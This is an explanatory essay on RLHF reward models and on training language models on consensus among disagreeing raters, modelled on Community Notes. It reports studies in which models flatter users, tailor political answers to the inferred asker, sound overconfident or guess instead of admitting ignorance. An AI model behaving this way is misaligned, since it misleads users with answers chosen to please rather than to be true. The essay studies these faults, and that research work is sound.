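# Training language models on agreement among raters who usually disagree

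## What a single reward model does and what would replace it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to write answers people prefer. Developers ask human raters (also called annotators or labellers) to judge the model's output. They train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Usually there is only one reward model, and it learns from the pooled judgements of all the raters.

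The alternative keeps this loop but changes the score. A text would earn a high reward only if people who usually disagree approve of it. X, formerly Twitter, already applies a similar rule in Community Notes, which lets users attach explanatory notes to posts. In 2025 a group that included members of the Community Notes team proposed training language models on the same signal, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). The hope is that this training would make models more accurate and less biased, and perhaps less overconfident.

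### How RLHF works

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with fragments about faith-based organisations and plant breeders' rights. So before starting RLHF, developers teach the model the question-and-answer format by training it on sample questions with good answers.

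The classic method is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each showing which of two answers the contractor preferred. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that comparisons are practical because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. But a comparison is only relative, so the rater still picks one answer even if both are false.

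The next step turns verdicts into scores, by means of a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a single score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose A. A gap of zero gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

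Developers use the formula to infer the scores from raters' choices. They take a language model, alter it to output one number instead of text, and adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$, averaged over all the pairs. If A scores 1 higher than B, each rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and each rater who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the average is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.

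Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the Bradley-Terry formula was originally a tool for matching players in games. They say it remains unclear why it should convert comparisons of text into rewards, particularly as each answer is compared with only a few others. They do not dispute that it works in practice.

More importantly, the formula has no term for who chose which answer. Suppose 100 raters fall into two camps, one of 70 and one of 30, where a camp is a group whose past ratings resemble one another and differ from those of the other group. In one comparison, everyone in the large camp chooses A and everyone in the small camp chooses B. In another, 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30 choose A. A wins the first comparison because its camp is larger, and wins the second with 70% of each camp. The reward model treats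 the two results alike because both split 70 to 30, which implies a score gap of about 0.85.

Raters commonly disagree on a large share of comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices were used in training. The small drop is decent evidence that the model generalised beyond the individuals it was trained on. It is much weaker evidence about the public, since all the contractors had come through the same hiring and screening. The team acknowledged this limit, describing the result as alignment to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its own contractors and researchers.

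Last comes the tuning itself. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was at the start. The second term is a penalty for drift. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the developers choose $\beta$ to set the price. For a single answer the penalty comes to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that tuning has made 20 times as likely loses 0.3 from its reward.

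The penalty exists because the score only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to raise it produces absurd output. Examples in the web edition of Lambert's RLHF Book include readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers, repeated text and sudden switches of language. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

Lambert describes RLHF as now being one part of a longer sequence of training stages, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check whether the answer is right. There is little reason to ask raters from different camps for their opinion on these tasks. A consensus score (any number that measures how far approval extends across camps) is most likely to help on questions that a person has to judge.

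### Accurate, unbiased, overconfident

Everyday usage tends to run these words together, and a good deal of confusion follows if one lets it.

An answer is accurate if its factual statements agree with the best available evidence. To test this, someone has to check the statements against sources rather than ask raters whether they liked the answer.

A model is unbiased here if its errors, omissions and emphasis do not favor one camp. Testing for this requires a comparison, such as asking matched questions about politicians of both parties and checking whether the model treats them differently. A model that gets one claim in five wrong is inaccurate but unbiased if its mistakes fall evenly on both sides. A model could also be biased while writing only true sentences, if it chose only the truths that embarrass one party.

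Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, which is the match between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true. If only seven in ten are true, the model is overconfident. If it had stated 70% confidence in those same statements, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them without getting any more facts right. Calibration is only visible over many statements, but a rater who compares two answers sees one pair at a time and may mistake a confident tone for competence.

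On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. The same tuning brought no significant improvement on two standard sets of questions about social stereotypes. Accuracy can therefore improve without a matching improvement in bias. But these results reveal little about how a consensus score would affect either, since stereotyping is different from leaning towards a political camp. Ouyang and colleagues also tried telling the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, and the tuned models were more likely than GPT-3 to give a truthful, uninformative reply instead of a confident falsehood. That is encouraging, but it isn't a calibration test, because it doesn't compare stated confidence with how often the models were right.

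The contractors also put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that did not follow the team's final standard.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Users of X write the notes, other users rate them, and an algorithm picks which ones the public sees. Twitter opened the pilot, then called Birdwatch, in January 2021 to American accounts with a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), whose authors all worked at Twitter, describes the pilot. Contributors wrote short notes on posts they thought were misleading. Other contributors rated the notes helpful or not helpful, with "somewhat helpful" added later, and could give reasons. After 45 weeks, 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes,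 and 7,544 people had supplied about 160,000 ratings, 58% of them "helpful".

At first, the pilot required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". This rule had the same flaw as the single reward model, since a large enough majority from one camp could get a note approved. The team replaced it with bridging, which favours content that has approval across camps over content that is merely popular overall. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), an interview with the team, explains the principle without mathematics. The algorithm uses each rater's history to find notes that are rated helpful by people who have disagreed in the past. It infers the main line of disagreement from the ratings alone, without data on who is on the left or the right. It then gives each note a score, called the note intercept, for the approval that this disagreement cannot explain.

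A note with a high enough score gets Helpful status and appears under the post for everyone. Contributors are anonymous. They have to earn the right to write notes and can lose it if others find their notes unhelpful. X publishes the code and the data. The team says X has no button for promoting or demoting an individual note, though it can remove one that breaks the platform's rules.

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report in *Supernotes*, a paper on AI-written notes, that on 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note wins enough support from a diverse set of users to appear. The team does not see this as a defect, since some proposed notes are bad and some posts need no note. But a chat assistant can decline to answer only occasionally, so one trained on a consensus score would have to say something on exactly the questions where Community Notes shows nothing.

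Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which Wojcik and colleagues distinguish from whether it improves readers' understanding of the claims in a post. Raters may reject a well-sourced note because it sounds combative, and many may like a note with a weak factual basis because it fits what they already believe. Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argues in the interview that bridging solves this problem because people who disagree substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. The case for training on consensus depends heavily on that claim, which here comes from the people who built the system.

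### The RLCF proposal

Li, De and colleagues set out the idea in June 2025 in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, later published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. They first propose that language models write notes alongside human contributors, with all the notes going into one pool that only humans rate. The models would work quickly and could cover obscure misleading posts that no volunteer gets round to.

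The same ratings could also be used to train the models that write the notes, an approach called RLCF. Li and colleagues contrast it with ordinary RLHF, which they say often relies on simple pairwise preferences from a small group of labellers, whereas RLCF would draw on the whole community. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a note, and the system would combine these predictions into an expected consensus score that the language model would be trained to increase. They claim that the community's feedback can improve a model's ability to write "accurate, unbiased, broadly helpful notes", and they suggest that Community Notes might become a foundation for aligning AI with a plurality of viewpoints more generally.

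The ratings directly measure only the last item in that quotation. Accuracy and freedom from bias would have to accompany broad approval, by roughly the mechanism Baxter describes, and Li and colleagues themselves list persuasive but inaccurate notes among the risks. The claim does not mention calibration, and nobody has claimed that training on consensus would also make models less overconfident.

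The paper is also a research agenda. RLCF occupies a few paragraphs under the first of six proposed lines of work (another is AI assistance for human raters), and the group did not train a model on the proposed reward or compare RLCF with RLHF. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, including Keith Coleman, who runs the product, and Baxter, who also co-wrote the Birdwatch paper and the paper with the 91% figure. They know the system very well, but they also have a stake in it, and they produced a fair amount of the evidence about how well bridging works.

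Training a general assistant is a further step from writing notes, because an assistant answers whatever people ask, while a note is a short text about one post. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a general assistant by reinforcement learning on a consensus score and compares it with one trained on a single reward model. RLCF as sketched would differ from InstructGPT in more than the rule for combining ratings. It would also use a large volunteer community instead of 40 contractors, and ratings of individual notes instead of choices between pairs. If the RLCF model came out better, any of these changes might be the reason. A clean test of the consensus score would use the same raters and ratings for both models and change only the rule for combining them.

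## Which errors of a single reward model consensus can remove

A consensus score uses disagreement between raters to find errors, so it can only catch errors that raters disagree about. Some errors of a single reward model are of this kind, but others come from tastes that nearly everyone shares, and several don't come from raters at all.

### Four parts of a rating

Suppose, for simplicity, that raters mark each answer on a ten-point scale. One rater's mark is then the sum of four things:

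$$\text{rating} = \text{true quality} + \text{shared error} + \text{camp error} + \text{individual noise}$$

Individual noise, such as a bad mood or a misread sentence, makes one person's mark differ from the marks of similar people. Camp error pushes the marks of a whole camp up or down. Shared error pushes the marks of all camps in the same direction. If one camp overrates an answer by 5 and the other underrates it by 1, the shared error is the average of the two, +2, which leaves camp errors of +3 and −3. With two camps, the camp errors are always equal and opposite.

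Now average the marks of $n$ raters, a share $p$ of whom belong to the first camp:

$$\text{average} = q + s + (2p-1)\,c + \text{noise of about } \sigma/\sqrt{n}$$

where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is shared error, $c$ is the first camp's error and $\sigma$ is the typical noise in one rater's mark. The number of raters appears only in the last term. Hiring four times as many raters halves the noise and does nothing else, provided the new ones come from the same mix. Camp error depends on the mix: it has its full effect if everyone belongs to one camp and vanishes if the camps have equal weight. Shared error stays the same whatever $n$ and $p$ are.

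In an invented example, a panel of 70 raters from one camp and 30 from the other scores three answers to the same question, and each rater's scores have noise of 2 points. The plain answer has a true quality of 6, and neither camp systematically misrates it. The slanted answer has a true quality of 5, but the large camp overrates it by 3 and the small camp underrates it by 3. The smooth answer has a true quality of 4, and everybody overrates it by 3.

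| Answer | True quality | Average of all 100 raters | Average with equal weight for each camp | Average in the less favourable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Slanted | 5 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Smooth | 4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

These figures leave out the noise, which shifts the average of 100 raters up or down by about 0.2. With this noise, the slanted answer would beat the plain one on about three out of four panels of that size. With 10,000 raters in the same proportions, it would win almost every time, so adding raters only makes the wrong result more reliable. Counting the camps separately puts the plain answer back ahead of the slanted one. But the smooth answer, which is the worst of the three, still gets the highest rating in every column.

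Ratings alone can't show that the raters all overrate the smooth answer, because the ratings depend only on the sum of its true quality and the raters' shared error. If the quality were 3 points higher and the shared error 3 points lower, every rating would be the same. Detecting the shared error requires checking the answer against evidence from outside the panel.

Whether an error is shared also depends on who is on the panel. If the panel is split evenly between left and right but everyone on it has a degree, a mistake typical of graduates is a shared error. Adding people without degrees as a separate camp turns the same mistake into a camp error, which consensus can reduce. On some questions, such as how much a country should tax inheritance, there may be no true quality for a camp to be wrong about. Consensus can still favour an answer that both sides accept, but the gain is then in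 fairness rather than accuracy.

### What a single score does with disagreement

In RLHF, raters usually choose between two answers instead of giving marks. Their choices may depend on something the reward model has no access to, such as who the rater is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on such choices by the standard method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

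Ranking answers by Borda count can produce a different winner from majority rule. Suppose 60 raters in 100 rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. 60% of raters prefer A to each rival, so its Borda count, the average of these shares, is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model gives its highest score to B, the answer that nobody puts last. Without C in the data, A wins by 60 to 40. An ordinary reward model can therefore favour a compromise, but whether it does depends partly on which bad answers the developers happened to include. In this example, it would switch to A if more than two thirds of raters ranked A first. A consensus score would favour compromise by design.

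Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so training removes it from the answers. As an invented example, suppose 80 in 100 users lose 1 point each from seeing the information and the other 20 gain 10 points each. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the reward model scores the answer without the information about 1.4 higher because 80 in 100 users chose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can be guaranteed to recover the average benefit.

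Consensus may not preserve the grant information. If each camp names the answer it prefers, they name different answers and there is no agreement to reward. It would be better to ask whether each answer is helpful, as Community Notes does with notes. Richer students might well accept an answer with one paragraph they don't need, while poorer students would mark down an answer without it.

If disagreement affects all the answers in the same random way, the standard method ranks them by average benefit, except in some unusual cases. An ordinary reward model therefore works well despite individual noise, and doesn't need a consensus score to correct for it.

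Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on real comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one in response to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer). This happened in 52.4% of cases after training on the helpfulness data alone, 3.7% after the harmlessness data alone and 25.1% after both. Training on the harmlessness data alone was not a solution, because that reward model picked the more helpful of two ordinary answers only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

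Next they trained a reward model on both halves to predict a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. The harmful reply now won in 13.4% of cases, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. Ranking by the bottom of the range scores an answer roughly as its harshest judges would, which is close to the idea of a consensus score. When the team ranked by the middle of the range, the harmful reply won in 32.1% of cases, so the gain came from ranking by the bottom and not from the new reward model. This is probably the most encouraging result here for consensus, though the two "camps" were two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, and the team didn't tune a chatbot on the reward model.

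### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for group preferences in seven open reward models, mainly using 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible reply, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the replies of 60 demographic groups. How closely they matched overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match with all respondents. But the order of the groups by closeness of match was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.3 among ethnic groups.

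Camp error could produce this pattern, because similar raters would bias different reward models in the same direction. But the groups that the models matched best don't fit the usual story of a left-wing bias. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Adding a description of a particular group to the prompt made almost no difference, so that doesn't seem to be an easy fix.

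The study measures resemblance and cannot measure error, because opinion questions have no correct answer. It also does not trace the resemblance back to the raters. Part of the resemblance may arise because a reward model that gives all the replies nearly equal scores will look most like whichever group is most divided. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

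An earlier study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer political lean, but its cause fits poorly with the consensus idea. The study used a language model to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The raters could be the cause of this result taken alone.

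Then the team trained new reward models on data about truth instead of preference. They used four datasets of right and wrong answers, covering science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, a mix of questions designed to draw out false answers, and very simple facts. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Little of the data was political (about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others), and the team had removed what they found. They also checked whether similar wording in false answers and right-wing statements might explain the lean. It did for the dataset of simple facts but not for the other three. The lean also varied by topic, and on taxes both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher.

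The labels in these datasets recorded facts, so there was no obvious camp error for a consensus score to remove. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that the models may have picked up some of the political associations in pretraining, before any rater was involved. Consensus could still help indirectly. If both camps rated plenty of political text, the reward model would have direct evidence about politics instead of having to extrapolate from science quizzes. This is a guess, and the benefit would come from having more relevant data, not from the consensus score itself.

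More recent work suggests that the political leaning measured in finished models depends partly on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave survey questions to six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' replies to 500 strongly partisan questions were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the items. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

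The team also asked the models which reply the person asking wanted to hear. When the person gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic reply 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default lean is real but partly reflects a guess about the asker, whom the models usually described as a researcher or pollster. The team admits that a model's reports about its own reasons are weak evidence, but the shift in the replies doesn't depend on them. A fixed sympathy for one party would look like camp error, but changing the answer to suit the person asking is a different fault, which a balanced panel will not necessarily remove.

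### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn raters' mild preference for it into a strong habit in the model.

If 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that goes along with a user's factual mistake over one that doesn't, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred answer a score about 0.41 higher. Perfect tuning would multiply the odds of that answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where gap is the difference in scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds go up about 58 times. A model that agreed with the mistake half the time would then do so 98% of the time, and one that agreed 10% of the time would do so more than 86% of the time. A model that agreed only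 once in 10,000 answers would still do so in fewer than 1%. Real training changes the odds less than this, but in the same direction.

To find out how often reward models favour the mistake, the team took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user wrongly suggests that it can. For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with open reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes.

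The team then picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, picking from a larger sample produced more sycophantic answers, while on the other prompts it produced fewer. This is good support for the mechanism. The 30–40% figure is less secure because the team generated the two sets of answers with different instructions and did not control for length or warmth of tone, so some of the gap may come from style. On most prompts, the correction scored higher.

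Whether consensus reduces sycophancy depends on why raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder, even if they know the user is wrong. People in every camp probably feel this, so it is a shared error. Raters may also hold the same mistaken belief as the user and prefer the answer that confirms it. If the belief is common in only one camp, this is camp error, and raters from the other camp will object. A consensus score might therefore reduce flattery of partisan beliefs but not change the answer about muscle and fat. The two explanations need separate tests. One place to start is the team's untested prediction that sycophancy is greater when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers.

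Who rates which answers would also matter for consensus. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object that a system can represent diverse views across all its users while mirroring each user's own view back to them. If conservatives rated only the answers to conservatives, and progressives only the answers to progressives, both camps might rate the answers highly, and a careless score would record broad approval. They direct this objection at methods that judge the spread of a model's answers, and it is much weaker if both camps rate the same answer to the same prompt.

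A preference for longer answers may be another shared error. Fulay and colleagues mention earlier work that found this preference in some reward models, and there is no obvious reason why it should differ between political camps. If it doesn't, every camp would score long-winded answers too highly.

### Sounding sure and guessing

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models score an answer higher simply for stating high confidence. The team made two copies of each answer, identical except that one ended with a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models usually scored the confident copy higher, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. In some tests, the team added high confidence to the rejected answer and low confidence to the chosen one, and the reward models then preferred the rejected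 answer much more often than before.

Datasets for training reward models seldom contain confidence scores, so raters had hardly ever judged any. The reward model's preference for high confidence must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the general tone of the answers that raters chose. Asking both camps the same questions again would do little to remove it. Leng and colleagues instead retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones, which required no new raters.

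How much the preference harms calibration is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. They say that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, using expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. When the models answered directly, the error rose for Mistral-7B on five of six datasets, by less than 0.02 each time. For Llama3-8B it fell on four of six, including from 0.21 to 0.17 on a set of common-sense questions. The bias in the reward models is well supported, but these figures don't show that it reliably makes the tuned model more overconfident. Both tuned models are also small and old by now.

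Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on how developers score tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests reward them for guessing when they don't know the answer.

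"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point from answering, so it should say "I don't know", which scores 0. At 95% it would expect half a point and should answer. The proposal needs a reliable way of telling right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't need raters from different camps. If a politically balanced panel marked the same test without the penalty, guessing would still raise a model's expected score.

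Some false statements originate even earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Raters could penalise those errors later, but only if they notice them, and most people, whatever their politics, don't know a stranger's birthday. Unless they look it up, an invented date will probably seem more useful to them than an honest refusal.

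### Where consensus could help

The last column below is a judgement based on the likely causes, not on experiments.

| Fault | Likely cause | Could consensus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips in ratings | Individual noise | Not needed; more raters of any kind will do |
| Answers slanted towards the larger camp | Camp error in an unbalanced pool | Yes, this is the strongest case |
| A minority's strong need loses to a majority's mild dislike | Comparisons that hide the strength of preferences | Possibly, if the minority counts as a camp and raters judge each answer separately |
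| Political lean after training on factual data | Unknown, perhaps pretraining | Doubtful, except by adding ratings of political text |
| Agreeing with a user's partisan mistake | Raters who share the mistake | Probably, if both camps rate the same answer |
| Agreeing with a user to be kind | Shared error | No |
| Favouring long answers | Probably shared error | Probably not |
| Favouring high stated confidence | A reward model extrapolating from other features of the text | Unlikely, unless raters judge confidence against the facts |
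| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" | No, the scoring has to change |
| False statements that raters can't recognise | Gaps in the training text, then shared ignorance | No, someone has to check the facts |

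## Choosing a rule for consensus

A panel with two camps gives two approval figures for every answer, but training needs one number. Suppose 70% of raters belong to camp A and 30% to camp B. Answer X has the approval of 95% of A but only 20% of B, while 70% of each camp approve answer Y. A third answer, Z, pleases everyone in A and 45% of B. Here are four ways of combining the figures:

| Rule | X (95%, 20%) | Y (70%, 70%) | Z (100%, 45%) |
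|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all raters | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.835 |
| Mean with equal weight for each camp | 0.575 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Approval in the lowest camp | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Product of the camps' approvals | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

X beats Y only under the plain mean, and only because camp A has more members. Giving the camps equal weight still doesn't ensure that the winner has support in both, since Z then beats Y even though most of camp B reject Z. Y ranks first only under the lowest-camp rule and the product rule.

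The lowest-camp rule is the strictest of the four, and it has some bad side effects. If we add a small camp of contrarians, only 5% of whom approve of any given answer, X and Y tie at 0.05, whereas the product still ranks Y higher (0.025 to 0.010). The rule can also greatly reduce overall approval for a tiny gain in one camp. Suppose one camp has 99% of the raters and the other has 1%. One answer pleases everyone in the large camp and 10% of the small one, and another pleases 11% of each. The lowest-camp rule prefers the second answer, although overall approval falls from 99% to 11%, while the product prefers the first by a wide margin.

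The rule also underrates answers with few ratings. If seven people from A and three from B rate Y, chance will usually make approval in one camp look lower than it really is, and the rule uses the lower figure. When true approval is 0.70 in both camps, that figure averages 0.57 over many such panels. With 70 raters from A and 30 from B, it averages about 0.66.

The product of the camps' approval rates is a compromise between their mean and their minimum. It responds to proportional changes, so doubling B's approval of X from 20% to 40% would make up for halving A's. It also shrinks as the number of camps grows. An answer that 70% of each camp approves scores 0.49 with two camps and 0.03 with ten, so products are comparable only when the number of camps is the same.

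### Rules in use

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and tunes the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

However, it takes each group's average over all the answers and then finds the lowest average, which is a looser requirement than consensus on each answer. A model could please 95% of A and 50% of B on half the prompts, and do the reverse on the other half. Each group's average approval would be 72.5%, higher than the 70% minimum for a model that always gives answers like Y. If the rule took the lowest group approval for each answer and then averaged, the alternating model would score 50% and the other model 70%. Developers who want every answer to appeal to both groups have to take the minimum before they average. The groups in the paper's tests were also artificial.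 In one test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several rules in actual training. They used a formula from earlier work that covers a whole range of rules:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_g}\right)$$

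Here $r_g$ is the reward from group $g$, $N$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ is an adjustable parameter. The score approaches the equal-weight mean as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the lowest group's reward as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity, and the highest group's reward as $\alpha$ approaches plus infinity. X scores 0.575 at zero, 0.33 at −5 and 0.20 at minus infinity, while Y scores 0.70 for every value of $\alpha$.

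The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, and the model being trained was a small version of Google's Gemma. Given a multiple-choice question, it had to predict how popular each option was, or rank the options. For each country, a separate small model estimated how people there would answer, and the reward was higher the closer Gemma's answer came to that estimate. The team tried combining the countries' rewards by using the mean, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive rule of their own that gives more weight to countries where the model has done poorly.

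The paper recommends the adaptive rule, but its figures give little reason to choose it over the mean. The two rules produced matching results on two of the reward types, probably because the adaptive rule switches to the mean whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9, and the index was about 0.99 on those rewards. Training on the lowest country's reward didn't reliably help the worst-served country either. In one ranking test, that country scored 0.44 under this rule and 0.47 under the mean.

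Gaps this small may be due to chance. Srewa and colleagues also acknowledge that survey answers from different countries may be fairly easy to reconcile. If all the groups want much the same thing, every rule will produce much the same model. Neither this experiment nor MaxMin-RLHF shows what happens when opposing camps of real raters judge an assistant's open-ended answers.

Polis, an online consultation tool in which people vote on one another's statements, first sorts participants into opinion groups according to their votes. For each statement, it estimates each group's chance of agreement as $(\text{agree}+1)/(\text{votes}+2)$, then multiplies the estimates to get what it calls group-aware consensus. The added numbers act like one imaginary vote for and one against, which pull the estimate towards 0.5, most strongly when a group has cast few votes. If three people in a group vote and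 all agree, the estimate is 0.8 instead of 1, and if nobody in the group votes, it is 0.5.

Meta introduced its own community notes in 2025 and rates them with a "Helpful Consensus" score that combines two measures. The first counts helpful ratings from contributors who have rated enough notes to have a track record. The second measures agreement among contributors who have usually disagreed. The number of raters a note needs to pass depends on who they are. Meta describes the score in its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), which asks for policy advice from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions.

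### The Community Notes score

All these rules need groups, whether developers define them or an algorithm finds them. Community Notes instead places each rater on a continuous line, which Wojcik and colleagues consider an advantage because it avoids the extra assumptions of clustering.

The method is called matrix factorisation. Imagine a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, containing 1 for a helpful rating, 0 for an unhelpful one, and mostly blanks. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

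$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The global term $\mu$ measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is the extra leniency of rater $u$. The viewpoint factor $f_u$ places the rater on the main line of disagreement, and $f_n$ describes how strongly the note appeals to one end of it. The note intercept $i_n$ captures the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the consensus score. For example, if $\mu$ is 0.2, $i_u$ is 0.1, $i_n$ is 0.3 and $f_n$ is 0.3, the model predicts 0.9 for a rater with $f_u = +1$ and 0.3 for an equally lenient rater with $f_u = -1$.

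The program starts with guesses for these numbers and adjusts them all together until its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. Raters who keep approving the same notes end up with similar factors.

To see what the intercept measures, give everyone in camp A a factor of +1 and everyone in B a factor of −1, and set $\mu$ and all the $i_u$ to zero. The closest possible prediction for each camp is its average rating, so for answer X:

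$$i_n + f_n = 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad i_n - f_n = 0.20$$

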